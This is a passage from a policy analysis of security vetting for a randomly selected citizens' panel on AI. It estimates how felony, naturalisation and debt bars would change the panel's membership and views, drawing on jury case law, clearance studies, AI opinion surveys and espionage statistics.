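However, a bar lowers the affected group's expected numbers on every panel, whereas chance variation evens out across panels. The bar also makes very unrepresentative panels more common. About 9% of panels would have seven or fewer Black members, which is half the number expected without the bar, compared with about 2% if there were no bar. The bar on naturalised citizens has a stronger effect on a smaller group, raising the chance of a panel with no Asian members from less than 1% to about 12%.

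A bar on people with felony convictions would exclude them from every panel, whereas a panel drawn at random would include none of them only about once in 5,000 draws. Quotas could keep the number of Black or Asian panelists steady, but the panel would still have no one with a felony conviction.

### Jury pools as a yardstick

In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that criminal juries must come from a fair cross-section of the community. Louisiana had left women out of its jury pools unless they volunteered in writing. Under the ruling, a jury pool may not systematically leave out distinctive groups, though each jury need not resemble the community.

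*Duren v. Missouri* (1979) turned this principle into a test. A defendant has to show that the missing group is distinctive, that its share of the pool is not fair and reasonable given its share of the community, and that the selection process systematically causes the gap. The state can still defend the process by showing that it advances a significant state interest. Missouri had let women opt out of jury service, and women made up about 15% of the pools in a county where they were 54% of adults.

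None of the bars considered here would produce a racial gap nearly that large. The felony bar would reduce the Black share of a panel from 14% to 11.7%, a drop of 2.3 percentage points. Many courts have rejected claims that a jury pool underrepresented a group when the gap was below about ten points. But a panel could exclude every Asian American and still pass that test, since they are only 5.5% of adult citizens. For a panel meant to include small groups, the loss relative to each group's own size is a more useful measure. Black people would lose about 16% of their seats under the felony bar, and Asian people would lose about 61% of theirs under the naturalisation bar.

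Courts have generally allowed governments to keep people with felony convictions off juries. Federal law excludes them unless they have regained their civil rights, and many states have similar rules. The legal scholar Brian Kalt estimated in 2003 that such exclusions covered more than 6% of American adults and about 30% of Black men, close to what the later figures from Shannon and colleagues suggest. The sociologist Darren Wheelock found in a study of Georgia's counties that the state's exclusion considerably reduced the number of Black men eligible to serve.

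The comparison with juries is imperfect. The cross-section rule protects criminal defendants and would not apply to an AI panel unless a legislature copied it. A jury also decides one case, while a standing panel might set policy for the whole country. Courts tolerate the felony exclusion for juries, but because of these differences, their tolerance is weak evidence that a panel could exclude the same people and still claim to represent the public.

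### What happened to people the Navy vetted

The losses above come from categorical bars. The most detailed evidence on how individual adjudication affects different groups comes from the US Navy. Lo, Ciani and colleagues studied sailors, Marines, civilian employees and contractors in *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (2023), written for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. They matched clearance records with personnel files that listed race, sex and age. Between 2017 and 2019, adjudicators could have made decisions on 420,600 of these people.

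| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 393,271 | 93.5% |
| Neutral | 25,077 | 6.0% |
| Unfavourable | 2,252 | 0.5% |

"Unfavourable" means that the government denied or revoked a clearance. "Neutral" covers people without a final decision, including those whose cases were still pending and those whose agency had withdrawn their eligibility for administrative reasons. A pending case may matter little to an employer if the person can do other work in the meantime, but a panelist with a pending case could not read the files. Some neutral results would therefore, in effect, exclude people from a panel.

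The results hardly differed by race. Adjudicators reached a favourable decision for 93.6% of Black personnel, 93.5% of White, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander personnel, and 93.7% of Native Americans. Lo and colleagues found no conclusive difference between men and women either. In a study this large, a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point between Black and White personnel would have been statistically significant, so the study probably did not miss a large gap.

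For active-duty and reserve personnel, the researchers could also compare people by birthplace. The favourable rate was 93.54% for those who were not US citizens at birth and 93.51% for those who were. People born in Africa had a slightly lower rate, 92.4%, but only 15 of them had an unfavourable result, so the difference could easily be chance. These figures seem inconsistent with the refusals of people with parents in Taiwan or siblings in Russia, but the study put everyone born in Asia into one category, which would combine a sailor from the Philippines with one from China. A separate comparison of "high-risk" birth countries concerned terrorism, not espionage.

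Lo and colleagues reported one exception. Native American women had 21.5% higher odds than White women of having at least one negative event, such as a suspension of access or a security incident report. This result is weak because it was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in a single direction, and the wider model was not statistically significant.

The uniformity of the results is a little surprising. Age and type of employment made almost no difference either, even though a 19-year-old recruit and a 50-year-old contractor bring very different histories to vetting. Mismatching the two sets of records could also have produced such uniform results, but the researchers matched more than 99% of people by Social Security number and reported no such problem.

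A later study, PERSEREC (2024), did find differences among 437,162 people going through adjudication across the Defense Department in the 2022 financial year. Race and sex had statistically significant but weak relationships with how long decisions took, who was formally warned that the government intended to refuse them, and who did not get a favourable result. In a group that large, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant. The published summary does not give rates for each group, so the number of panel seats affected cannot be calculated, but "weak" suggests that the effect on 100 people would be small.

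### Why a lottery would reach different people

The people in the Navy data had already passed through several filters. Lo and colleagues suggest that enlistment standards and the clearance guidelines discourage people with debts or drug offences from applying, which would leave mostly "clean" cases in every racial group. The military also rejects some applicants before they reach clearance adjudication, and contractors have the same reasons to avoid difficult cases as they have to avoid applicants with family abroad.

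The conviction figures make this explanation plausible. Among all adults, Black people are about four times as likely as others to have a felony conviction, yet Black and White Navy personnel received unfavourable vetting decisions at the same rate, 0.5%. It is more likely that few people with serious convictions reached vetting than that adjudicators gave old convictions little weight. A lottery has no recruiter to turn such people away, so adjudicators would have to assess them.

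Navy personnel also differ from the public in sex and age. About 76% were men, and almost two-thirds were under 40. Some were immigrants, since at least 7% of the active-duty and reserve personnel were not American citizens at birth. But an immigrant who has joined the armed forces has already given the government a reason to trust her, unlike the nurse from Chengdu, who was picked at random from an address list.

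Better data from other agencies would help, but Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues (2022) found in a RAND study, *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, that no stage of the clearance process records an applicant's race. Agencies record race separately when they hire people, so researchers have to join the two sets of files, as PERSEREC did for the Navy.

Even without a race question, investigators can often infer an applicant's race or sex from the paperwork or an interview, as Beaghley, Paige and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*. They recommend asking applicants to volunteer demographic information in a survey kept apart from their files. The organisers of an AI panel could do this easily, since they already collect such information to meet their quotas. They would only have to record who failed vetting and at what stage.

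Even basic clearance statistics are unreliable. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit agency, checked 305 statistics that seven agencies were supposed to supply to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. It found that 191 (63%) were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 118 inaccurate figures, 60 were off by at least 50%. The audit covered figures such as processing times and the number of people with clearances, not differences between racial groups. The errors do not discredit the Navy study, which used individual records rather than these summaries, but they are a reason to distrust any confident claim about how the whole system treats applicants.

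### One hundred seats under individual adjudication

If a random panel had the same vetting results as the Navy's personnel, it would lose fewer than one member in 100 to an unfavourable decision. If every neutral result also counted as a loss, it would lose between six and seven in 100. Even that estimate may be too low, because the public has more debts and convictions than people who seek defence jobs.

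A rough calculation suggests how much worse a random panel might do. The refusal rates used here are invented, because nobody has published real ones. If adjudicators refused a quarter of the people with debts in collections, a fifth of those with felony convictions and a fifth of naturalised citizens, the panel would lose between 5 and 12 members, allowing for overlap as before. If they refused half of the people with debts instead, it would lose between 10 and 20. Debt matters most here because it is so common, and the guidelines leave adjudicators a lot of room to decide whether someone is dealing with it responsibly.

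With the lower refusal rates, and again the 2021 neighbourhood figures for debt, the panel would lose at most two of its 12 Black members and five of its 61 White members. After replacement, the Black share would be about 11.6%, down from 12.3%. Chance alone would usually change the share by more than that. A panel that began with 20 to 33 people with debts would still have 15 to 25 before replacement.

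Small groups with a particular foreign tie could still disappear from the panel. People born in China make up about 7% of naturalised adults and would fill less than one seat on a panel of 100. Refusing all of them would barely change the panel's overall composition, but it would leave almost no Chinese immigrants on a body that deals partly with competition between the United States and China. Averages for "Asian" or "foreign-born" panelists would not show this.

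The calculation also leaves out drug use. The Bond Amendment bars current users, including cannabis users, from receiving a security clearance, so a random panel could lose more people than calculated.

Others would drop out before anyone judged them, so they would not appear in any count of denials. Officials at five of the seven agencies told GAO that people usually take between three and ten days to fill in the background form. The U.S. Agency for International Development found errors in half of the forms it received, while DCSA, which handles most investigations, reported errors in 5%. A panelist with two jobs has less reason to finish and correct the form than someone applying for a career in defence. The form may be particularly hard for the 37% of naturalised citizens who told the Census Bureau that they speak English less than very well.

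## Whether losing groups also means losing viewpoints

The seat losses calculated above would make a vetted panel's makeup differ from the public's. That alone doesn't establish the argument's fourth premise, that losing these groups defeats the purpose of the lottery, at least for anyone who values the lottery because it represents the public's opinions. The panel's members could still hold opinions similar to the public's. Even if their opinions differed, they could reach the same decision as an unvetted panel.

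Viewpoint skew is the gap between a panel's opinions and those of the population it was drawn from. Suppose organisers fill every vacancy with a random person who passes vetting. The expected share of panelists holding an opinion then shifts by the proportion of people who fail, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who fail and those who pass. If 10% of the public would fail, and they are 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to want strict limits on AI, expected support for strict limits falls by two points. If both groups are equally likely to want strict limits, expected support stays the same, even if vetting changes the panel's demographic makeup.

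A shift of a few points changes a decision only when the vote is close. Suppose 101 panelists vote by simple majority without influencing one another. If vetting lowers support for a proposal among potential panelists from 65% to 62%, the chance that the panel approves it falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. If vetting lowers support from 52% to 49%, the chance falls from 66% to 42%.

### Juries without opponents of the death penalty

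Nobody has run an experiment comparing vetted and unvetted panels. The closest experiment concerns American murder trials. When prosecutors seek a death sentence, the court may remove potential jurors who say they could never vote for one, a practice called death qualification. The same jury usually decides guilt first, so these opponents of the death penalty are excluded from that decision too.

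Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, tested whether this matters. They studied 288 Californians eligible for jury service, most of them recruited through newspaper advertisements, after screening out people who admitted they could not judge guilt fairly in a capital case. Of the 288 participants, 258 would consider a death sentence and 30 would never impose one. Everyone watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of the real trial of a man who had stabbed another outside a bar, then chose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty. Most of them then discussed the case for an hour in juries of 12 and voted again privately.

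| Voted not guilty | Would consider a death sentence | Would never impose one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 22.1% | 46.7% | 24.6 points |
| After an hour's discussion | 13.7% | 34.5% | 20.8 points |

Those who would never impose a death sentence were more likely than the other group to be women and, less clearly, to be Catholic, but the two groups' recorded backgrounds did not otherwise differ significantly. A court could therefore remove a distinct viewpoint from a jury without much visible change in its makeup.

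The results also support doubts that demographic balance guarantees a balance of opinion. Age, sex and education had almost no relationship with a juror's first vote. Support for the death penalty predicted it best, but the correlation was only 0.19, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in how harshly people voted. Removing the 30 opponents lowered the overall share of not-guilty votes from 24.7% to 22.1%, a drop of about a third of one vote on a jury of 12. That can still matter on a jury that must be unanimous, because one person can block a verdict, but it would matter less on a panel that decides by majority.

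Another objection to the premise is that deliberation changes people's minds, so their starting opinions may not matter much. An hour of discussion moved both groups toward manslaughter but narrowed the gap between them by only about four points. A citizens' assembly may spend weeks on a question, and more time might have narrowed the gap further. But discussion can only spread arguments that somebody in the room makes, and a longer meeting may not produce an argument if vetting has removed the people most likely to make it.

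The experiment does not show whether the juries would have decided differently, because none reached a verdict within the hour. Cowan and colleagues had not expected them to. They also had to discard one jury because a member who had recently starred in a production of *Twelve Angry Men* dominated the discussion with arguments from the play. One forceful person can affect a small group more than a moderate change in its membership.

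The evidence that the two groups held different opinions is stronger. Cowan and colleagues' volunteers were 93% White and lived in a fairly wealthy area, but earlier researchers had found the same pattern elsewhere. Hans Zeisel, for example, collected 464 first votes from people who had served on real juries in Chicago and New York. He sorted the votes by how evenly each jury split, and in 10 of the 11 comparisons, jurors with scruples about the death penalty voted guilty less often.

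Removing the opponents also seems to have affected the jurors who remained. People on mixed juries, which had two to four opponents of the death penalty, correctly answered an average of 9.18 of 14 questions about the evidence, against 8.54 on juries without any. The opponents did not have significantly better memories, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only jurors who would consider a death sentence. Having to argue with someone who disagreed may have made them think harder about the evidence. People on mixed juries did not remember the judge's instructions noticeably better. On both kinds of jury, they got about 12 of 18 true-or-false questions about the instructions right, when guessing would have produced nine.

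Samuel Sommers found something similar with race in 2006. White members of racially mixed mock juries raised more facts than White members of all-White ones. Changing who is present can therefore affect a group's work even if the average opinion stays the same.

### The Supreme Court's reasons for allowing such juries

The US Supreme Court upheld death qualification in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the practice made juries somewhat more likely to convict. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, considered the studies of this effect flawed, but his legal reasoning did not depend on that.

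Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Rehnquist refused to extend the fair cross-section rule from jury pools to individual juries. He added that even if the rule did cover juries, it would protect distinctive groups such as Black people, women and Mexican Americans, not people who merely share an attitude. The Constitution also requires an impartial jury, but Rehnquist saw no evidence that any of McCree's jurors had failed to decide the case fairly. He also accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in jurors who could apply the law to both guilt and sentencing.

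Critics reply that excluding people for an attitude can disproportionately exclude members of a protected group. Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification* cites a survey by Fitzgerald and Ellsworth in which the rule would have excluded about 15% of White people and 25% of Black people. Justice Thurgood Marshall estimated in his dissent that the practice excluded at least 11 to 17% of potential jurors who could have judged guilt impartially, and that a disproportionate number of them were Black people and women. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* argues that later data consistently show the same racial pattern.

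Like the earlier jury cases, this one is a poor guide for an AI panel. A defendant can have a fair trial before 12 people who hold similar views, but a citizen panel is supposed to find out what the public would think after studying a question. A panel that lost everyone who distrusted official assurances would do that badly, even if each remaining member were impartial.

### People with felony convictions and trust in government

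Courts and legislatures often justify keeping people with felony convictions off juries by claiming that they would side with defendants. *A Field Study of the Presumptively Biased* (Binnall, 2014) tested this claim by giving a questionnaire to 242 people with convictions, 245 eligible jurors and 218 law students who were also eligible for jury service. The questionnaire is scored from 12 to 60, with scores below 36 indicating a leaning toward the defence and scores above 36 a leaning toward the prosecution.

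People with convictions averaged 33.29. They favoured the defence more than eligible jurors in general did, but their difference from the law students was not statistically significant. Their views also varied widely. Binnall reports in *The Exclusion of Convicted Felons from Jury Service* that nearly a third were neutral or favoured the prosecution.

Binnall's *Cops and Convicts* reports an average score of 38.86 on the same questionnaire among 211 California law enforcement officers. They leaned toward the prosecution about as far as people with convictions leaned toward the defence. Most officers would presumably pass security vetting. A panel that barred people with convictions would therefore lose members who tend to doubt the authorities and keep members who tend to believe them. However, both samples were volunteers, and the questions were about criminal trials, not AI.

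Binnall (2018), in *Jury diversity in the age of mass incarceration*, also looked at how people with convictions behave in a group. He formed 19 mock juries from 101 Californians, including 21 people on parole, and showed them a re-enacted bank robbery trial. Parolees raised an average of 3.43 new facts each, compared with 1.09 for other jurors, and took up more of the discussion time. Yet the 14 juries that included parolees covered no more facts overall than the five that did not (8.3 on average, against 8.6). Other jurors apparently raised the same facts when no parolee was there. With only five juries without parolees, Binnall could have missed a moderate difference. He also measured the quality of discussion, not the verdicts.

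An AI panel would often have to decide how far to believe a government agency or a company, so its members' trust in institutions could matter more than their views on crime. The political scientists Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman argued in 2010 that people learn from contact with police, courts and prisons to distrust government and withdraw from politics. In the surveys they analysed, people who reported such contact, from police questioning to long prison terms, were less likely to vote or otherwise take part in politics.

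Later research has confirmed the link with voting but made its cause less clear. *Political Participation Amid Mass Incarceration* (White, 2021) reviews good evidence that short jail stays reduce voting. In Harris County, Texas, where the courts assign cases at random to stricter or more lenient courtrooms, a jail sentence lowered later turnout by several percentage points. The effect of long prison terms is less certain, because many people who go to prison seldom voted beforehand. Barring people who have been to prison removes some distrust of the state from the panel, whether prison caused that distrust or distrustful people are more likely to end up there.

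### What different groups think about AI

Surveys allow a more direct test of whether vetting would change a panel's opinions on AI. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults what effect they thought AI would have on society over the next 20 years (*Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, 2026).

| Group | Mostly negative | Mostly positive |
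|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% |
| All adults | 40% | 16% |

Asian adults stand out, and they would lose the largest share of their seats if a panel barred naturalised citizens, but they would hold few seats even without the bar. If we apply these percentages to the panel calculated earlier, and give people of other races the national average, the bar would raise the expected number of pessimists from 39.7 to 40.5 out of 100 and lower the number of optimists from 16.3 to 15.8. Both changes are too small to notice on a single panel.

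On some questions the groups mostly agree. Majorities of White, Hispanic, Black and Asian adults told Gottfried and colleagues that AI is advancing too quickly. Landemore and Tang want their assembly to help set the pace of AI development. Removing members of any one of these groups would probably not reverse the assembly's majority on that subject.

The calculation assumes that immigrants think like other people of the same race, which may be wrong. The survey results are not broken down by birthplace. There is also little information on income. Pew Research Center (2026), in a report on chatbots and health, found that upper-income adults were more likely to use chatbots, but people can use a product often and still want it strictly regulated. Gottfried and colleagues did find that the differences between Asian adults and others remained after they accounted for income and education.

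Even without these figures, the earlier formula shows how large the skew could be. If naturalised citizens differed from everyone else by 20 points on some question, removing all of them would shift the panel by 2 points. If people with a debt in collections differed by 10 points, barring them all would shift it by 2 to 3 points. The three categorical bars together would remove perhaps 32 to 45% of the public, so a 20-point difference would shift the panel by 6 to 9 points, enough to change many close votes. Individual adjudication might remove 5 to 12%, so the same difference would shift the panel by 1 to 2.5 points.

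But average opinions leave out what people know from experience. In an earlier study using the same trial recording as Cowan and colleagues, Reid Hastie and two colleagues found that poorer jurors saw nothing unusual in the defendant carrying a knife and were less likely than middle-class jurors to infer that he had planned the killing. A survey on attitudes to crime might not have revealed that difference. Similarly, a panelist who has dealt with debt collectors might notice a risk in a persuasive AI system that other panelists would miss, even if they had all given the same answers to a survey about AI.

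### People who would decline to be investigated

Vetting could also skew a panel by changing who volunteers. An invitation that mentions an investigation into debts, relatives and past offences may put off people who distrust the government, including many who would pass. No published study appears to have tested whether background checks deter people from volunteering for citizens' assemblies or similar bodies.

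The effect could be large. Suppose 30% of the people who would otherwise volunteer distrust the government. If half of them and a tenth of the others decline because of the investigation, the distrustful share of the pool falls to 19%. These rates are invented, but an 11-point drop is bigger than any of the shifts estimated above. Quotas for age, sex and education might not correct it. Since most people ignore invitations to assemblies anyway, organisers would have no obvious sign that distrustful people were declining more often.

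The indirect evidence is mixed. People who have had contact with the criminal justice system vote less. The University of Kansas (2020) describes research that extends this pattern to their relatives (*Study shows how contact with law enforcement, even for family members, decreases political participation*). But White considers the evidence on relatives mixed, and notes that researchers know less about other kinds of participation than about voting.

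Binnall found contrary evidence in interviews in Maine, the only state that lets people with felony convictions serve on juries without restriction. His interviewees generally respected the jury system. They saw their eligibility as a sign that the state trusted them, and wanted to live up to that trust. Some people with convictions might therefore welcome an invitation to an AI panel, but an investigation could make the invitation seem less like a sign of trust.

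Organisers could test this cheaply by mentioning vetting in a random half of the usual 13,000 or so invitations. If 2% of that half accepted, compared with 3% of the other half, they would almost certainly detect the difference. They could also ask both sets of volunteers how much they trust the government, which would give a rough idea of whose views the panel was losing. They would have to tell everyone about the vetting before anyone took a seat.

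### Why a larger panel would not remove the skew

Organisers can enlarge a panel to reduce the risk that bad luck in the draw makes it unrepresentative. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) calculated how many members a panel needs to reflect a population to a given accuracy. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many members, whatever the size of the population. But their result assumes that everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, and vetting gives some people no chance.

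Suppose vetting removes 15% of the public, and those people are 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to hold a certain view. If 40% of the public holds that view, about 37% of the people who can pass vetting will hold it.

| Panel size | Typical error from chance | Error from vetting | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 3 points | 5.7 points |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 3 points | 3.9 points |
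| 1,600 | 1.2 points | 3 points | 3.2 points |

The total error is smaller than the sum of the errors from chance and vetting because the two sometimes cancel out. On a panel of 100, chance causes more error than vetting. On a panel of 1,600, most of the remaining error comes from vetting, and adding members would do little more than make the panel a more precise sample of the people who can pass vetting.

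A larger panel can still include members of a small group if some of them pass vetting. Naturalised citizens born in China would fill an average of about 0.7 seats on an unvetted panel of 100. If adjudicators approved one in five of them, only about one in eight panels of that size would include anyone from this group, while a panel of 1,000 would usually have one or two. A categorical bar would exclude them from panels of any size.

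## How much risk panelists add and how much vetting removes

Vetting may be worth losing some people and viewpoints if it keeps dangerous secrets from getting out. How well it does this depends on why a panelist would reveal one. Investigators can find some causes for concern before the first meeting, such as a false identity or a large unpaid debt, but others arise only after the panelist joins the panel.

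### Five ways a secret could get out

A panelist might already be working for a foreign government or a rival company when she accepts the invitation. Investigators can check her identity and look for unexplained income or hidden contacts, so vetting has a reasonable chance of detecting her, but a careful agent can still pass. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a PERSEREC study of 209 Americans involved in espionage since 1947, describes Walter Kendall Myers, whom Cuban intelligence recruited and told to look for a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department, received a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance, and spied for Cuba with his wife for three decades.

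A lottery would have blocked that route, because people can't apply for an invitation as they can for a job. If organisers sent 13,000 invitations in a country with 250 million adult citizens, a given agent would have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of receiving one. If 3% of people accepted and 100 of the resulting 390 volunteers got seats, the agent's chance of reaching the panel would be about 1 in 75,000. A foreign service with 1,000 agents in the United States would have little more than a 1% chance of seating any of them. An agent's odds would be better in a small country. The calculation also assumes that organisers check that the person who arrives is the person they invited.

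A foreign intelligence service would do better to wait for the draw and then try to recruit someone who had won a seat, because vetting cannot detect a recruitment that has not happened yet. One retired Army officer in Herbig's study already held a Top Secret clearance as a defence contractor in Hawaii when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. He was 59, and he began a relationship with her. He later gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence, and disguised her identity when he reported his foreign contacts. Prosecutors did not charge her, and his lawyer attributed his conduct to love, so it is not certain that anyone had sent her.

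Coercion is easier to anticipate. A foreign police force could threaten a panelist's brother, or a lender could offer to forgive her debt in exchange for information. Panelists usually have the relatives abroad or the unpaid bills before the panel meets, and adjudicators are supposed to consider both under the clearance guidelines. But investigators can see who is exposed to pressure much more easily than they can predict who would give in. The nurse from Chengdu might never be threatened, or she might report a threat the same day. Coercion is also not among the leading motives that Herbig lists for Americans who began spying after 1990.

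Vetting is weakest against a panelist who leaks because she believes the public ought to know something. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who are among Herbig's leak cases, both had clearances when they took the records they gave to the press. Someone like this may have no debts, no foreign ties and a history of honesty. Investigators might learn more by asking whether she trusts AI companies and the government, but refusing people because of their answers would remove sceptics from a panel that needs them. Members of an AI panel would also have more reason to leak in this way than people in most workplaces, because they would be looking for dangers that a company had played down. A member who thought she had found one might not accept being outvoted.

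The last danger is carelessness, which seems much more likely than treason in a group of 100 amateurs. A panelist could leave her notes on a train, tell her husband too much over dinner, or paste a confidential document into a public chatbot for help understanding it. Vetting can identify people who have mishandled secrets before, but most members of the public have never handled any. Training panelists and keeping the documents in one room would probably each reduce the risk more than vetting.

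### Calculating the expected loss

A simple formula puts the risk from recruitment and coercion into numbers:

expected loss = N × A × Y × H

N is the number of panelists, A is the chance that someone approaches a given panelist during her term, Y is the chance that a panelist who is approached yields, and H is the harm that would follow if what she knows got out.

If each member of a 100-person panel has a 10% chance of being approached and a 2% chance of yielding if approached, the expected number of leaks is 100 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2. The expected loss is therefore a fifth of H. The chance of at least one leak is slightly lower, about 18%, because some panels would have more than one. If every panelist has read the same document, a second leak adds little harm, so the formula slightly overstates the loss.

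Vetting mainly reduces Y. Halving Y halves the loss, but so does halving the size of the panel, the chance of an approach, or the harm that the documents could do. Halving all four would reduce the loss to a sixteenth. Organisers who rely on vetting alone therefore depend on a large reduction in Y, the factor they know least about.

Agents already in place, principled leakers and careless panelists can reveal information without anyone approaching them. Their risk has to be added separately, as N times the chance that a panelist reveals something unprompted, times H. This limits what vetting can achieve. For example, if carelessness and principled leaks made up half of the total expected loss and vetting did not reduce them, halving the rest would reduce the total by only a quarter.

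### Why population figures are too reassuring

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) looked for everyone whom the authorities or other sources had identified as a spy on American soil between 1990 and 2019, and found 1,485 people. He directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that generally favours immigration. In an average year, about 1 in 13.1 million native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents committed an offence in his database. At those rates, about one in 44,000 panels with 90 native-born and ten naturalised members, serving for two years, would include an identified spy.

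That population rate is a poor guide to the risk on an AI panel, because it reflects how rarely people have valuable secrets as well as how rarely they agree to betray them. Most people know nothing that a foreign government wants, so foreign governments leave them alone. A panel would give secrets to 100 people, few enough for a foreign intelligence service to study each one and look for the panelist with the worst debts or the strongest grievance.

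The service would also need to recruit only one panelist. If each of the 100 panelists had a 1% chance of yielding, and the service approached them all, it would have a 63% chance of recruiting at least one.

But approaching all of them would be reckless, because people who refuse may tell someone. If half of those who refused reported the approach, a service that tried ten panelists would almost certainly alert the organisers. A panelist who knows whom to call, and is confident that she won't lose her seat for calling, therefore protects the other 99, which lowers A without excluding anyone.

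### Screening for something rare

Tests for a rare trait tend to flag many more people who lack it than who have it. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would betray the panel's secrets, and vetting flags half of such people and 10% of everyone else. The 10% is within the range estimated earlier for individual adjudication. The other two numbers are invented, because nobody has measured them.

Among a million people, 100 would be betrayers, and vetting would catch 50 of them. It would also flag 99,990 of the 999,900 loyal people. About 2,000 loyal people would lose their chance of a seat for each betrayer caught.

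The general calculation uses *b* for the share of people who would betray secrets, *d* for the share of betrayers whom vetting flags, and *f* for the share of loyal people whom it flags:

loyal people excluded per betrayer caught = *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b*)

The next table keeps *d* at one half and *f* at 10%, and varies the share who would betray secrets.

| Share who would betray secrets | Loyal people excluded per betrayer caught | Chance of any betrayer on an unvetted panel of 100 | Chance on a vetted panel of 100 |
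|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 63% | 43% |

Vetting catches half of the betrayers but cuts the panel's risk by slightly less than half, because it also removes loyal people, and undetected betrayers take a few of the seats those people would have filled. At a base rate of 1 in 100, many panels would have several betrayers, and vetting would often miss at least one.

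Whether 2,000 exclusions are too many depends on how much harm one betrayal would do. If we count each wrongful exclusion as one unit of harm, including its effect on how well the panel represents the public, vetting is worthwhile when a betrayal would cause more than roughly 2,000 units. Leaking a summary of test scores would probably cause less harm than that, though it might embarrass a company and help its rivals a little. A leaked working method for producing a dangerous pathogen could kill thousands of people, which would easily justify the exclusions.

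When the base rate of betrayal is higher, vetting is worthwhile at lower levels of harm. If 1 person in 100 would betray secrets, vetting is worthwhile when a betrayal causes more than about 20 units of harm, so it might be justified even to protect the test scores. If the harm is ten times greater, vetting is worthwhile at about a tenth of the base rate. People who agree about how well vetting works may therefore disagree about whether to use it, only because they differ on how tempting a panel would be to foreign governments or on what its members would read.

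The most doubtful assumption is that vetting catches half of the betrayers. If it flagged only 10% of them, the same share it flags of everyone else, it would exclude a tenth of potential panelists without making the panel safer. Vetting helps only to the extent that the traits it looks for are more common among people who later betray secrets.

### What known spies had in common

Many known spies had passed vetting. Of the 209 people in Herbig's study, 138 held a security clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Among the 67 who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance and 29 (43%) did not.

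These numbers make it hard to believe that vetting catches nearly everyone, but they do not show that it is useless. People with clearances have much more to betray, and millions of Americans have held one, so 138 known spies in almost 70 years is a small number. Nobody can count the people whom vetting stopped or who never applied because they expected to fail.

Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified material. Myers's wife, Gwendolyn, for example, transcribed the notes he brought home. Ten relied on what they remembered from earlier access. Both methods could work against a panel. Investigators who clear a panelist learn little about a spouse who might sell what she tells him. Guards can collect phones and notes at the door, but panelists can still remember what they learned.

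Herbig classifies 60% of the recent group as volunteers, meaning people who offered to spy, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited three-fifths of the other 40%, and family or friends recruited the rest. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba, began spying after a fellow graduate student introduced her to Cuban intelligence, and she continued for 17 years. A panel's organisers could warn members about strangers who ask questions, but members would find it harder to follow a warning about old friends.

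Some spies in the recent group had jobs unrelated to secret work, including a truck driver, a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. Just over half of the group were 40 or older when they started spying, so preferring settled, middle-aged panelists would offer little protection.

#### Money and debt

Money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s. It was still the most common motive, although 68% of the recent group received no payment.

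A financial motive does not imply debt, since a person with no debts can be greedy. To find out whether debt predicts spying, researchers would need to compare the share of spies who had serious debts beforehand with the share among their loyal colleagues. Even a strong link might not make debt a good test. Suppose that half of all future betrayers had a debt in collections. Because 20 to 33% of adults have one, people with such debts would be only two to four times as likely as others to betray secrets. At a base rate of 1 betrayer in 10,000 people, barring everyone with such a debt would exclude 4,000 to 6,600 loyal people for each betrayer caught, which is considerably worse than in the original example. An adjudicator who approves people with a sensible payment plan would exclude fewer, but her refusals would catch more betrayers than the same number made at random only if she refused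 the riskier people.

#### Foreign ties

The evidence linking foreign ties to espionage is stronger. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22% of Herbig's recent group. In Herbig's previous study, from 2008, 65% of American spies were native-born, according to Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists. Up to 35% were therefore not native-born, while naturalised citizens are about a tenth of adult citizens today. Foreign-born people made up 60% of Nowrasteh's database, and their yearly rate was about six times that of native-born Americans.

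His database is an imperfect guide to the risk from panelists, though. It includes visitors and other non-citizens, who would not serve on a citizen panel. He also defines espionage broadly. More than half of the offences were violations of the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts sales of weapons and military technology abroad. Many of the 172 Mexican-born people in the database had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminal groups, which is weak evidence about whether a Mexican-American panelist would leak the results of an AI safety test.

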